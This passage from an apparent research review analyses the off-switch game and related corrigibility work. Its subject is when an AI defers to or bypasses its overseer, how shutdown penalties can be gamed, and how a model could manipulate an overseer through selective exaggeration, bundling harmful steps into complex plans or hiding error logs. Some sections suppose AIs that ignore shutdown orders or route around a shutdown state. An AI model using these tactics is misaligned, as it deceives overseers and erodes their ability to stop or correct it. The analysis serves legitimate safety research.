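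The penalty also has to outweigh any side benefit of avoiding the switch. In one of Carey's games, the AI gets as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing, so even a tiny drawback to avoiding its shutdown button is enough to stop it from doing so. If avoiding the button brings a tiny gain instead, perhaps because the AI can reuse the button's parts, it avoids the button. In the deletion example, a penalty of 0.2 leaves a margin of only 0.008, so the benefit of finishing slightly sooner could be enough to make the AI avoid the switch.

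Designers could instead make the AI less confident. At β = 5, an AI that is 85% confident defers even with no penalty for interfering with shutdown. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and adding more uncertainty reduced that value more steeply when the AI had more actions to choose from.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids estimating the overseer's noise. The agent gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off, and the weight on this term is so large that no task reward can outweigh it. The proof that the agent will wait therefore holds whatever the overseer's error rate, but this means the agent also waits for overseers whose decisions are worthless.

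### Manipulation is outside the game

In the off-switch game, the chance that the overseer approves an action depends only on the action's true value. The AI can choose whether to ask, but nothing it does while asking changes π. The theorems therefore show when an AI would leave the switch alone, but not that it would also refrain from trying to influence the overseer's decision.

If the agent could persuade the manager to approve everything, doing so would be worth 8 to it, the same as bypassing her. Asking honestly is worth 7.81 at β = 5. A penalty on bypassing her doesn't lower the value of persuasion, so the agent would rather persuade her than ask honestly.

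Selective persuasion benefits the agent even more. Suppose the agent can make a deletion look better than it is by a fixed amount, without knowing whether the files are duplicates. At β = 5, its best choice is to add about 7.9 points. This raises its expected value from 7.81 to 8.36 and the chance that the overseer approves a harmful deletion from 12% to 39%.

The agent gains from exaggerating even at β = 2, where it would defer without any penalty. Its best exaggeration is about 2.2 points, which raises the expected value from 8.93 to 8.96 and the chance that a harmful deletion gets through from 0.7% to 2.0%. The gain is small, but it shows that a positive Δ doesn't rule out manipulation.

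The agent trusts its own 90% estimate and exaggerates to add that estimate to the manager's noisy judgement. If the estimate is right, she benefits on average, although she no longer decides on the merits. If 30% of such deletions are actually harmful, the 7.9-point exaggeration lowers the average result for a manager with a β of 5 from 5.81 to 5.62.

Adding the observed-decision penalty would not reliably prevent the exaggeration, because that penalty depends on the β the designer assumes for the manager. Suppose the designer shares the agent's 90% estimate but assumes a β of 2 when the true value is 5. The 7.9-point exaggeration then lowers the manager's stop rate by 11.0 points, but the penalty reflects a fall of only 2.0 points.

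Nayebi adds a term that rewards the agent only if every statement it makes is true. This would rule out the exaggeration if the agent had to state it outright, but the agent could still pick true statements that favour approval and leave out the rest.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a benevolent goal does not solve the problem either. An AI that aims at human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may still gain from making sure that nobody uses the power to stop it. Usually only a few people hold that power, while the goal counts the welfare of many, so any harm to those few barely affects the total. At the dental practice, one manager can switch the AI off, while the goal counts the welfare of thousands of patients. Clark's argument applies to an AI that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. Clark accepts that an AI that is uncertain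 about its goal would rather defer, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and its overseers are rational enough.

### Learning about the overseer from her choices

In the original game, the AI starts with a belief about U. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the AI has to learn that belief. The person first sends a message containing her choices between pairs of options, some of them mistaken. The AI uses these choices to estimate what she values, then acts, defers or does nothing.

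An AI that is certain about its overseer's values provably never defers to her if she makes mistakes, even if the AI is wrong about those values. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference, though it may not be enough. In 1,000 simulations where the AI learned from 30 noisy choices, a version that kept only its single best estimate of her values never deferred, while three versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

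Benavoli and colleagues criticize Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational person as trying to minimize her own utility, which they find unrealistic. With only two options, however, this model only specifies how often she errs, so it gives the same predictions as any other model with the same error rates. The more important difference is that in the signalling game the AI's uncertainty comes from the data it has seen, so a designer can change that uncertainty by collecting different data.

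Bad data can also make a person look noisier than she is. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who have to choose between options they cannot compare, for instance because one is quicker and the other is fairer. A person faced with such a choice may answer differently when asked again. If the AI takes her reversals for random mistakes, it will overestimate β and be less likely to defer, even though she may be quite reliable when deciding whether to stop the AI. Letting people answer that they can't choose would avoid this error.

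### Costly questions, complicated plans and several agents

Asking also takes up the overseer's time. In the signalling game, if asking lowers utility at all, an AI that is certain of her values never defers, even if she is perfectly rational. In the deletion example with β = 2, the agent stops asking when an interruption lowers utility by more than 0.93. With β = 5, the penalty for bypassing her must be at least the 0.19 plus the utility lost to the interruption.

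A shutdown may also permanently prevent work that the AI would have done later. Suppose this work is worth F points, but the manager thinks only about tonight's deletion. At β = 2 she stops the agent 10.5% of the time, so Δ falls from 0.93 to 0.93 − 0.105F. It becomes negative once F exceeds about 9, which is less than the value of one good deletion. The problem mostly goes away if she can reject a proposal without shutting the agent down.

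The noise parameter probably varies between proposals, because people make more mistakes judging a forty-step plan than a single deletion. If β is 2 for a single deletion and 5 for a whole night's work, an agent that asks the manager about each deletion will have an incentive to bypass her on the whole night's plan. A designer who measured the manager's noise on single deletions would see no need for a penalty.

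This also gives an agent with goals of its own a way to manipulate her. It could bundle a harmful step worth −10 into a complicated plan and so raise her chance of approving it from 0.7% to 12%, assuming the rest of the plan is worth 0. It could do this without saying anything false. If the agent has to ask about one small step at a time, she judges more accurately but spends the evening answering questions.

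A correct model of the overseer can still give the wrong penalty if she oversees several agents. Agrawal and colleagues describe a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent, and a marketing manager with a β of 1 who can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the combined result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1.

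Either agent alone would defer to the manager, but only narrowly, since waiting is worth 0.49 and acting 0.48. When both agents are present, the only stable outcome in which neither chooses at random is that both launch without asking her. An agent that waits gives her the chance to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, so each acts first to prevent this.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents which defer individually also defer as a group if the values of their actions add up, but may not otherwise. In the advertising example, a designer who studied each agent separately would conclude that no penalty was needed. With two agents, the penalty for bypassing the manager must reach about 0.08 before each agent prefers to wait regardless of what the other does.

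## The off-switch game with an overseer who lacks information

An overseer who reasons perfectly can still make a bad decision if the AI knows something she doesn't. This can't happen in the original off-switch game, because the overseer always knows what the action is worth. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues give the overseer and the AI only some of the information each, and work out when the AI would still let her decide.

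### Who knows what

The state of the world is random, and the overseer and the AI each observe part of it. As in the original game, the AI can act, switch itself off or wait for the overseer's decision. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the true state and on whether the action went ahead. Waiting itself carries no penalty, the overseer is perfectly rational, and both sides know the rules and the odds. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal pair of strategies, the one with the highest average payoff.

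In the File Deletion Game, the overseer wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on just one version, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
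| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the overseer learns nothing about the code. Running it on version 1.0 is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. Running it on version 2.0 is worth +2 on average, so she allows it. The code therefore runs only in the two version 2.0 cases, which are worth −1 and +5. Counting the two stopped cases as 0, the average over all four is 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. The overseer's rule stays the same. The action now goes ahead in the cases worth +3, −1 and +5, for an average of 1.75, and no other pair of strategies has a higher average. So an AI that has exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational overseer will bypass her half the time.

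The File Deletion Game establishes this result, although the paper's introduction attributes it to Proposition 4.3. That proposition covers cases in which one side's information is redundant, meaning it adds nothing to what the other side knows. If the AI's information is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the AI always waits, and if the overseer's is redundant, there is one in which the AI never waits. The idea behind the proof is that a side that knows everything the other knows can decide alone without making any mistake the other could have corrected.

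The proof takes an extra step when the AI has only a blurred copy of what the overseer sees. If the AI had an exact copy, always waiting would be optimal because the overseer would make the best decision available. Blurring the copy can't raise the best possible payoff, and it doesn't change the payoff from always waiting, because an AI that always waits doesn't use the copy. Always waiting is therefore still optimal. In the File Deletion Game, each side has only half the information they need, so the proposition doesn't apply.

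### Why more information can mean less deferring

Extra information never lowers the payoff of the optimal pair of policies, provided it doesn't create new correlations between what the two sides observe. But it can make the AI defer less. One variant of the game has three equally likely software versions. Code of type A is worth +1 on version 1.0, −2 on 1.1 and +3 on 2.0, while type B is worth −5, +3 and +3 respectively.

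If the overseer can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI always waits, she allows the code only on 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI runs type A without asking and waits only with type B. She then knows that any code she is asked about is type B, so she stops it on 1.0 and allows it on 1.1 and 2.0, which raises the average payoff to 1.33. Knowing the code was type B would not have helped her when she saw only the first digit, because she couldn't tell 1.0 from 1.1.

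Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less often. Garber and colleagues describe a bug-fixing assistant that waits for the overseer when it sees few or some bugs and acts alone when it sees many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few.

In another version of the game, the AI and the overseer can exchange messages before the AI acts, with no penalty for sending them. Allowing more possible messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, since the pair can ignore them. If the AI can report everything it has observed, always waiting for the overseer's decision is optimal. But limited communication can make the AI wait less often, as in an example where it observes one of three situations. With no way to communicate, the AI always waits, and the average payoff is 7.5. With a choice of two messages, it tells the overseer which of two risky situations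 they are in and acts without asking in the third, which raises the average to 9.75. With three messages, it can always wait again, and the average is 10.25.

The third situation can be as likely as one wants, short of certainty, so a single extra message can take the AI from always asking to hardly ever asking. (With the payoffs as printed, an always-waiting plan also earns 9.75, but making two of the losses a quarter smaller breaks the tie in favour of acting alone.)

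These results arise because the payoff depends on which situations the action goes ahead in, not on who approved it. New information lets the pair distinguish situations that they previously had to treat alike. The optimal pair then chooses the best set of situations available to it, which may require the AI to wait more or less often. Waiting can also act as a signal, as it does with type B code, but Garber and colleagues find that information has the same odd effects on deferring when the overseer ignores that signal. For such an overseer, knowing more can even lower the payoff.

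Under the game's payoffs, the overseer is better off when the AI bypasses her. Garber and colleagues think the bypassing still matters, because the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Ignorance mistaken for irrationality

Garber and colleagues don't study penalties, so the consequences described here are inferred from their game. A designer who assumed that the overseer knew everything would expect the AI to wait, and would see no need to penalize it for bypassing her. In the File Deletion Game, always waiting would be the AI's best plan only with a penalty above 1.5 for bypassing her and another above 0.5 for switching itself off, which it would otherwise do whenever the code was legacy. Together the two penalties would cut the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. If the AI could tell her which code it had, it could always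 wait and the average would be 2.

Nayebi's agent, which ranks waiting above everything else, also waits no matter how the information is divided. But it gets the maximum truthfulness score even if it tells the overseer nothing about the code.

A designer who wrongly assumes that the overseer can see the code type will also misjudge how well she reasons. If the AI always asks, the overseer will seem to stop code worth +3 and allow code worth −1, but to decide correctly in both cases with 5 points at stake. This looks like noisy rationality because her apparent mistakes occur only where less is at stake. The noise parameter that best fits her choices is about 4.6, although she is perfectly rational and the true value is 0. The agent in the duplicate-files example stopped deferring at about 4.55, so an agent using this estimate there would bypass her.

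*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe. An observer who assumes that she knows her neighbourhood must attribute the detour to randomness, or perhaps to her avoiding a tempting doughnut shop. But she may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. The paper's program allows for such false beliefs as well as preferences and biases. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, 2018) similarly treats apparent mistakes as sensible actions by someone with wrong beliefs about what her actions will do. In simulations and a study with 12 people, this approach gave a more accurate account of what users were trying to achieve.

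In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, modelling the right type of error with the wrong parameter was often much better than treating the errors as noise. Even a rough guess about what the overseer knows could therefore help.

A designer who has a language model play the overseer might unknowingly give the overseer information that a real one would lack. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) studies models that draw on knowledge their character lacks, such as a foreign language.

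### Disclosure and concealment under a baseline

Suppose the records agent creates many duplicate patients on one night in four. Letting it continue is worth −4 to the practice manager on those nights and +4 on the others. She hasn't seen the error log, so she values letting it continue at the average, +2, every night. Her β is 1, which the designer knows, so she stops the agent 11.9% of the time. She would stop it 98.2% of the time if she knew about the duplicates, and 1.8% of the time if she knew the log was clean.

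The designer wrongly believes the overseer reads the log every evening. According to past records, the overseer stopped the agent on only 11.9% of bad nights. Noise alone can't push that rate below half, so the designer concludes that the overseer is biased towards leaving programs running, and sets the baseline for bad nights at 11.9%.

When the agent tells the overseer about the duplicates, her stop rate on bad nights rises to 98.2%. If the penalty uses the absolute difference, the agent is penalized for 86.3 points of influence because it told the truth. The designer sees nothing wrong with this, because he assumes that the overseer already knew about the duplicates and that something else must have swayed her. The agent would have avoided the penalty by keeping quiet. A penalty only on falls in the stop rate would not apply to this report, but it would apply to an honest report that the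 log is clean, which lowers her stop rate by 10.1 points.

The same belief can also let concealment go unpenalized. Suppose the designer uses the model-only penalty, which takes both stop rates from the human model. The agent removes the log summary that normally appears on the manager's screen, and her real stop rate on bad nights falls from 98.2% to 11.9%. In the model, she reads the log whatever is on the screen, so both predicted stop rates are 98.2% and the penalty is zero.

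| Penalty on a bad night, in points | Agent reports the duplicates | Agent hides them |
|---|---|---|
| Her real decisions against her past stop rate (11.9%) | 86.3 | 0 |
| Both rates from a model in which she has read the log | 0 | 0 |
| Her real decisions against her informed stop rate (98.2%) | 0 | 86.3 |

### As informed as she is, or as informed as she should be

Only the last row of the table gives the agent a reason to inform the overseer. Its baseline is for an overseer who has the information she ought to have, which the real overseer may lack.

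*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example that supports this choice. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the grab would be worth −840. The operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard and a 70% chance that the grab is safe and worth +430. Her expected value for the grab is therefore +49, and she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, although it shares her goals. If she understood a request for oversight as a warning, she would stop the robot. A baseline that predicts her actual response would attach no penalty to the robot's silence, because she would have let it proceed anyway.

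The draft EU AI Act discussed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treated manipulation as impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. The paper proposes a definition that prohibits withholding crucial information that could significantly affect the choice. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example of what can go wrong without such a standard when a system is trained on uninformed approval. People rate an agent's work from a log file, and the agent can earn better ratings by hiding its errors.

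However, a designer can observe what the manager decides with the information she has, but can only guess what she would decide with more. The observed decisions are even more useful if the designer has records of what was on her screen. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that people's preferences can be easier to learn from choices made under uncertainty than from clear-cut ones, even if people don't choose optimally.

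If the designer wrongly predicts what the manager would decide once she knows about the duplicates, the agent again has an incentive to manipulate her. For example, if she minds the duplicates less than the designer expects, an honest agent is penalized and can reduce the penalty by making the duplicates sound worse than they are.

The standard also can't be that the overseer should know everything the AI knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person chooses between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A short summary identifies the better setting, and the full manual also gives its value. A noisily rational person with a β of 1 gets 3.93 on average with the summary but 3.86 with the manual, because she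 picks the worse setting more often when she learns that little is at stake.

Emmons and colleagues also show that concealment can be hard to define. An assistant that removes incompatible versions from a list of software hides something from a user who doesn't know why the list is short, but a user who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the short list than from the full one. So a designer who wants to penalize concealment also needs to model what the overseer believes about the AI. Letting the AI explain itself removes this reason for hiding things, although Emmons and colleagues warn that explanations take time and people may misunderstand them.

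For a shutdown penalty, the informed baseline is still the better choice when the AI holds facts that the overseer lacks, because a baseline based on what she would decide without those facts gives the AI a reason to keep them from her. The designer can make the informed decision easier to predict by choosing a few facts in advance, such as the number of duplicates, and having a separate program show them to the manager every evening. Those facts would then inform her actual decisions, so the designer could measure the baseline instead of guessing it. The AI could still hide any problem that the designer did not anticipate.

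## Robots that decide whether to obey an order

In the off-switch games, an AI can avoid asking its overseer, but it stops if she orders it to. A more independent AI could decide whether to follow the order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies such robots, using "robot" for any autonomous system. The robot learns what a person values from her orders, and disobeys when it concludes that an order was a mistake. If its model of human decision-making is wrong, it can misjudge both what she wants and which of her orders to ignore.

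### Obedience falls as the robot learns

In each round, the person orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or takes another action. The value of an action to her is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and safety. Only she knows the weights, but the robot tries to do what is best for her. She is noisily rational. The robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

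Milli and colleagues simulated this game with 10 actions, 10 features and a β of 2, drawing the weights and features at random. At first the robot followed almost every order. As it learned, it disobeyed more often, until it followed only orders to take the best available action. It also achieved more value than a robot that always obeyed. With a noisier person, the robot learned more slowly but eventually gained more by overruling her, because she made more mistakes for it to correct.

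They also prove that if the human model is correct, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never errs, so forcing a robot to obey usually gives up some value. If the model is wrong, that argument fails, and the robot may already have learned to overrule the person often.

### Why a wrong β can leave the robot's choices unchanged

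The simulated robot used maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made her actual orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot acts the same even if its β is wrong. If β is a quarter of its true value, every estimated value also shrinks to a quarter, as in the earlier example of the hurried manager. The robot then values one action at 1 instead of 4 and another at 0.5 instead of 2, but it still prefers the first.

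The Bayes-optimal robot, which combines the orders with a prior belief about the weights, lacks this protection because the prior doesn't shrink along with the estimates. Suppose the records agent starts with an 80% belief that letting it continue is worth +2 to the practice manager and a 20% belief that it is worth −2. Then she orders it to stop. If the agent assumes a β of 0.5, the order raises the chance of −2 to 93%, and the agent stops. If it assumes a β of 2, the chance rises only to 40%, and the agent ignores the order. A maximum-likelihood agent choosing between the same two values would stop in both cases, because a stop order is more probable under −2 whatever β is.

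More generally, if at least one robot that acts on an estimate of the person's values would follow her first order, the maximum-likelihood robot follows it too. It rejects a first order only if no set of weights could justify it. This result requires an upper limit on the weights, because after a single order larger weights always fit better. Milli and colleagues see the result as a reason to prefer maximum likelihood, although the Bayesian robot does better when its model is right.

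### Whether the protection carries over to a penalty

Milli and colleagues don't discuss penalties, so applying their result to one is an inference. Their theorem shows that an error in β doesn't change the ranking of actions, which stays the same when every value is multiplied by the same positive number. Calculating a shutdown penalty also requires the probability that the overseer orders a stop, which depends on β.

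When the designer uses the same wrong β to learn the manager's values and to predict her decisions, the errors cancel only if she is equally noisy in both settings. Suppose the designer learns her values from orders she gives in the morning, when her true β is 0.5, but assumes that it is 1. If continuing is worth −1 to her, the designer estimates −2 and correctly predicts that she will stop the agent 88.1% of the time in the morning. In the evening her β is 2, and she would stop the agent only 62.2% of the time. The designer, still assuming a β of 1, predicts 88.1%, so an agent that has done nothing incurs an observed-decision penalty for the 25.9-point gap.

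Measuring her evening β correctly would lower the prediction to 73.1%. This would leave a false penalty of 10.9 points, because the estimate of her values would still be twice its true size. To remove the rest, the designer would also have to relearn her values with the correct morning β.

Even with correct stop probabilities, a wrong β can make the penalty too weak or too strong relative to the task. Suppose manipulating the manager would gain 3 points of finished work and incur a 4-point penalty. An agent with accurate estimates leaves her alone. If it learned her values using twice the true β, it estimates the gain at 6 points and manipulates her. It still ranks actions by task value in the same order, but the penalty is now too small to change its choice. Assuming too little noise has the opposite effect, making the penalty stronger than the designer intended.

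In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a system relies on distorted probabilities. They trained a small language model to predict the outcome when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past a fragile object, including the probability of a hazard. The predictions were accurate until they trained the model further on comparisons that correctly identified which of two outcomes was closer to the real one. This further training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated cases. As a result, a fixed safety threshold blocked many safe pushes. Choosing a new threshold recovered the loss, but this required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

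The cause there was the training method, not a wrong noise parameter, but the lesson for a shutdown penalty is similar. Designers need to check the predicted stop rates directly, because choosing good actions is weak evidence that those rates are right.

### Missing and extra features

Leaving something the person cares about out of the robot's model does more damage than getting β wrong. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, a maximum-likelihood robot with missing features disobeyed more than it would have with the right model, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. With extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more than with the right model and still outperformed the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

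A feature missing from the model can make a sensible order look like a mistake. Suppose the manager stops the records agent whenever it is mixing up patients' files, which happens one night in four, and otherwise lets it run. The designer's model has no feature for mixed-up files, and the features it does include have the same values every night. Her stops therefore look like occasional mistakes by someone who wants the work to continue, and the model predicts a 25% chance of a stop every night.

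On bad nights she would stop the agent every time, so the agent can lower her stop rate by 75 points before the observed-decision penalty applies. On good nights she never stops it, and the agent is penalized for a 25-point gap it didn't cause. More data about her decisions would only confirm the 25% average. Adding a long list of possible features would help if the list included mixed-up files, but the designer would need to observe more decisions to learn all the weights.

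### Orders explained away as mistakes

An AI may also dismiss an order because it overestimates how often people err. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a person who approves good plans 90% of the time and mistakenly orders a shutdown the other 10%. An AI that knows this may sometimes ignore her shutdown orders.

Suppose a supervisor stops all of an AI's harmful plans, but the AI believes she also stops 10% of its good ones by mistake. A good plan is worth 10 points and a harmful one −10, and the AI is 98% sure that its plan is good. Out of 100 such plans, it expects her to stop 9.8 good ones and 2 harmful ones. After a stop order, it therefore estimates an 83% chance that the plan is good and expects to gain 6.6 points by ignoring her, so it would obey only if the penalty for disobeying were higher than that. If she actually stops only 1% of good plans,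 about two thirds of her stop orders are correct, and ignoring one loses 3.4 points on average.

Strong beliefs can have the same effect even when the assumed noise is correct. A contributor to the post gives the example of an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may decide that you are biased against admitting your plain tastes. Similarly, an objection to an AI's plan would not persuade the AI if it had already attributed such objections to bias.

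The disobedience in the post's examples is often fairly mild. In a game of 100 rounds, an AI proposes an action and the person orders it to shut down. The AI stays on because it has 99 rounds left to propose something better, but it doesn't take the action she rejected. Giving her a third answer, "wait", solves this problem because the AI can then treat a shutdown order as a sign that no other action is worth trying.

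The sign error in Carey's game leads to much worse disobedience. The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ represents what the person wants and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In the 10% of systems with the sign reversed, the AI calculates 2 + 52θ and gets 2 or 54, so it prefers the risky action to both the safe one and a shutdown worth 0, whatever it believes about θ.

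This AI assumes that the person makes a mistake less than 1% of the time, so it doesn't start out expecting her orders to be wrong. But no value of θ it considers could justify a shutdown, so it can only explain a shutdown order as a mistake. In 5% of all games, the system is faulty and has a θ of 1. Losses in those games lower the average by 2.5 points, while the other games can add at most 1.9.

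Carey doesn't calculate a penalty, but one can be worked out from the game's numbers. The faulty AI learns nothing about θ from the person's orders, so it values continuing at 28 points, halfway between 2 and 54. It would obey a shutdown order only if the penalty for ignoring it were above 28 points. A designer who didn't know about the sign error would see no need for any penalty, because a working AI would treat the shutdown order as evidence that θ is 1 and stop, expecting to lose 50 points by continuing.

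If the designer used the faulty values to compute the baseline, the penalty for manipulation would fail too. The model would predict that she stops the risky action less than 1% of the time, although she has good reason to stop it whenever θ is 1. The AI could talk her out of nearly all those stops without incurring the observed-decision penalty.

### Orders too weak to change the robot's mind

An AI can fail to respond to correction even when it is considering the right possibilities. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape she wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If she places a block at the side, the robot can't be sure which shape she wants.

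The robot assumes that she acts as if she were building alone. Under the other goal, she would choose the side only half the time, so placing a block there is some evidence for her real goal. If the robot initially gave that goal a probability of b, it now gives it at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes her to be. A starting probability of 30% rises to at most 46%, so the robot completes the wrong shape. Placing a block on top would be evidence against her real goal, so when b is below one third, neither move will make the robot build what she wants.

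Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that assumes the human chooses her moves partly to communicate. It takes a block at the side as a clear signal of the goal that requires it. They prove that this resolves the robot's uncertainty in one step for tasks where signalling doesn't make the work worse, if both players are close to perfectly rational.

The new assumption can also be wrong. Suppose 10% of people want the first shape, 90% want the second, and nobody is trying to signal anything. The original robot always builds the second shape and is wrong for 10% of people. The new robot misreads half of those who want the second shape, because they happen to put their first block at the side, so it is wrong for 45%. Lazarski and Fisac argue that such robots give people more control even when the model is inaccurate, because people's moves have more effect on what the robot does. For shutdown, this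 seems worthwhile if an unnecessary stop does little harm. A designer can get the same benefit more directly by giving the overseer an unambiguous stop command, provided the AI treats it as a command and not merely as evidence.

### Hard-coding the shutdown order

Carey also considers an AI that is hard-coded to shut down when ordered, so it no longer decides whether the order is a mistake. The person can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the AI starts on the risky one anyway. Working systems earn 1 point and faulty systems earn 0, for an average of 0.9. With the same payoffs, the person can raise the average to 1.45 by ordering the risky action when θ is 0 and stopping the AI only when θ is 1.

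The hard-coded order works only if the AI enters a state in which it can receive the order. When Carey adds a way around that state, the faulty AI takes it, because it expects the person to order a few shutdowns by mistake and can avoid them only by staying out of that state. Once again, 5% of games end in a loss of 50, and the person's average is negative.

A small penalty might prevent this detour. The faulty AI estimates the chance of a mistaken shutdown at below 1% and values continuing at 28 points, so it expects the detour to save it less than 0.28 points. If the detour has no other advantage, a penalty of 0.28 points is enough, which is about a hundredth of the penalty needed to make the AI obey a shutdown order voluntarily.

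But the small penalty is enough only because the AI predicts her behaviour badly. The AI could keep its mistaken view of her values and still learn from experience that she orders a shutdown whenever θ is 1. It would then expect to lose 54 points in half the games, so the detour would be worth 27 points. A designer who tested the penalty before the AI had learned this would set it far too low.

A large reward for shutting down is a poor alternative because it makes working systems shut down too. Carey instead wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and an AI with a slight incentive to keep it and none to disable or ignore it. The module should work even if the AI has the wrong values, beliefs or list of possible actions. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Carey's work, likewise argues that an AI that learns its values still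 needs additional safeguards.

### Testing for a wrong human model

Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect that its model lacks important features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it also calculates what it would have done if that were the only order it had ever received. A maximum-likelihood robot should almost always agree with a single order, because with enough features some set of weights can justify nearly any action. If the robot disagrees too often, it infers that features are missing and obeys every order from then on. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

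The test is most useful when many features are missing. If the robot has ten randomly drawn actions to choose from and knows about only one feature, the best action must be the one with either the most or the least of that feature, so an order for any of the other eight shows that the model is wrong. If the robot knows about nine of the ten features, however, some set of weights can make any of the ten actions the best. The robot then passes the test even though its model lacks a feature, which might be the one that matters for a shutdown.

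The test is even less useful for a choice between stopping and continuing. As long as the two options differ in some feature in the robot's model, the robot can find weights that justify either choice. A manager could order ten stops for reasons outside the model, and the robot would find weights that justify each order taken separately. Carey's sign error is easier to catch, because the faulty AI considers only two values of θ and neither can justify a shutdown or the safe action.

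Carey objects that the test won't catch errors in how the AI classifies actions. Suppose a person repeatedly orders the better of two actions, but the AI treats both as the same action and always carries out the worse one. The AI predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the test and continues making the mistake indefinitely. If the better action is a shutdown, the AI fails to carry out every shutdown order, even though its records show complete agreement with her.

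The same mistake could defeat a penalty for manipulation. Suppose the records agent's log has the same entry, "halt", for a five-minute pause and a full shutdown. The agent could persuade the manager to order a pause instead of a shutdown without changing her measured stop rate, and more data from that log wouldn't reveal the problem.

A better test is whether one set of values can explain many of a person's decisions. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates both what a person wants and how noisy her behaviour is. If her behaviour looks very noisy under every goal the robot considers, its list of goals is probably incomplete.

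In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot's list of possible goals included keeping the cup away from a laptop but not away from the person. When people were told to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct goal, with little noise, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were told to keep the cup away from their bodies, the robot found that none of its goals explained their movements well. But when the person started in a different position, some movements that kept the cup away from the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the person was trying to protect the laptop.

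In a separate study, 12 people physically corrected the arm while it worked. When the robot's list of features lacked the one they were correcting, the robot behaved better if it estimated how noisy their corrections were than if it assumed a fixed amount of noise. The difference was not significant when the list was complete. Adding features can make a robot more obedient, but Bobu and colleagues warn that it can also make the remaining gaps in the robot's model harder to detect, because some listed goal may explain the person's behaviour by coincidence.

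Their robot learns little or nothing from a correction it can't explain, whereas Milli and colleagues' robot starts obeying every order. Obedience is the better response to shutdown orders, since an order that the model can't explain may be the first sign of a serious fault. But obedience doesn't prevent manipulation, so if a test shows that the human model is wrong, a designer should also stop using that model for the baseline.

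More recently, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) described a robot that tries to identify what is missing by examining how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. If the distance to the laptop is always about the same, she was probably controlling it. If it varies widely, she may not care about it, or she may have been concentrating on something else. The robot tells her which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. It then assumes a different level of noise for each feature, with less for those it told her to consider.

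In simulations, the robot learned people's goals better when it chose its questions this way than when it asked about random features. In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after the robot named the uncertain feature improved what it learned. Demonstrations given without guidance, or after people watched the robot perform the task, made what it learned slightly worse on average. The robot always named the right feature in that study, so the study tested whether asking people helps, not whether the robot could find the problem. The robot also can't ask about a feature missing from its list.

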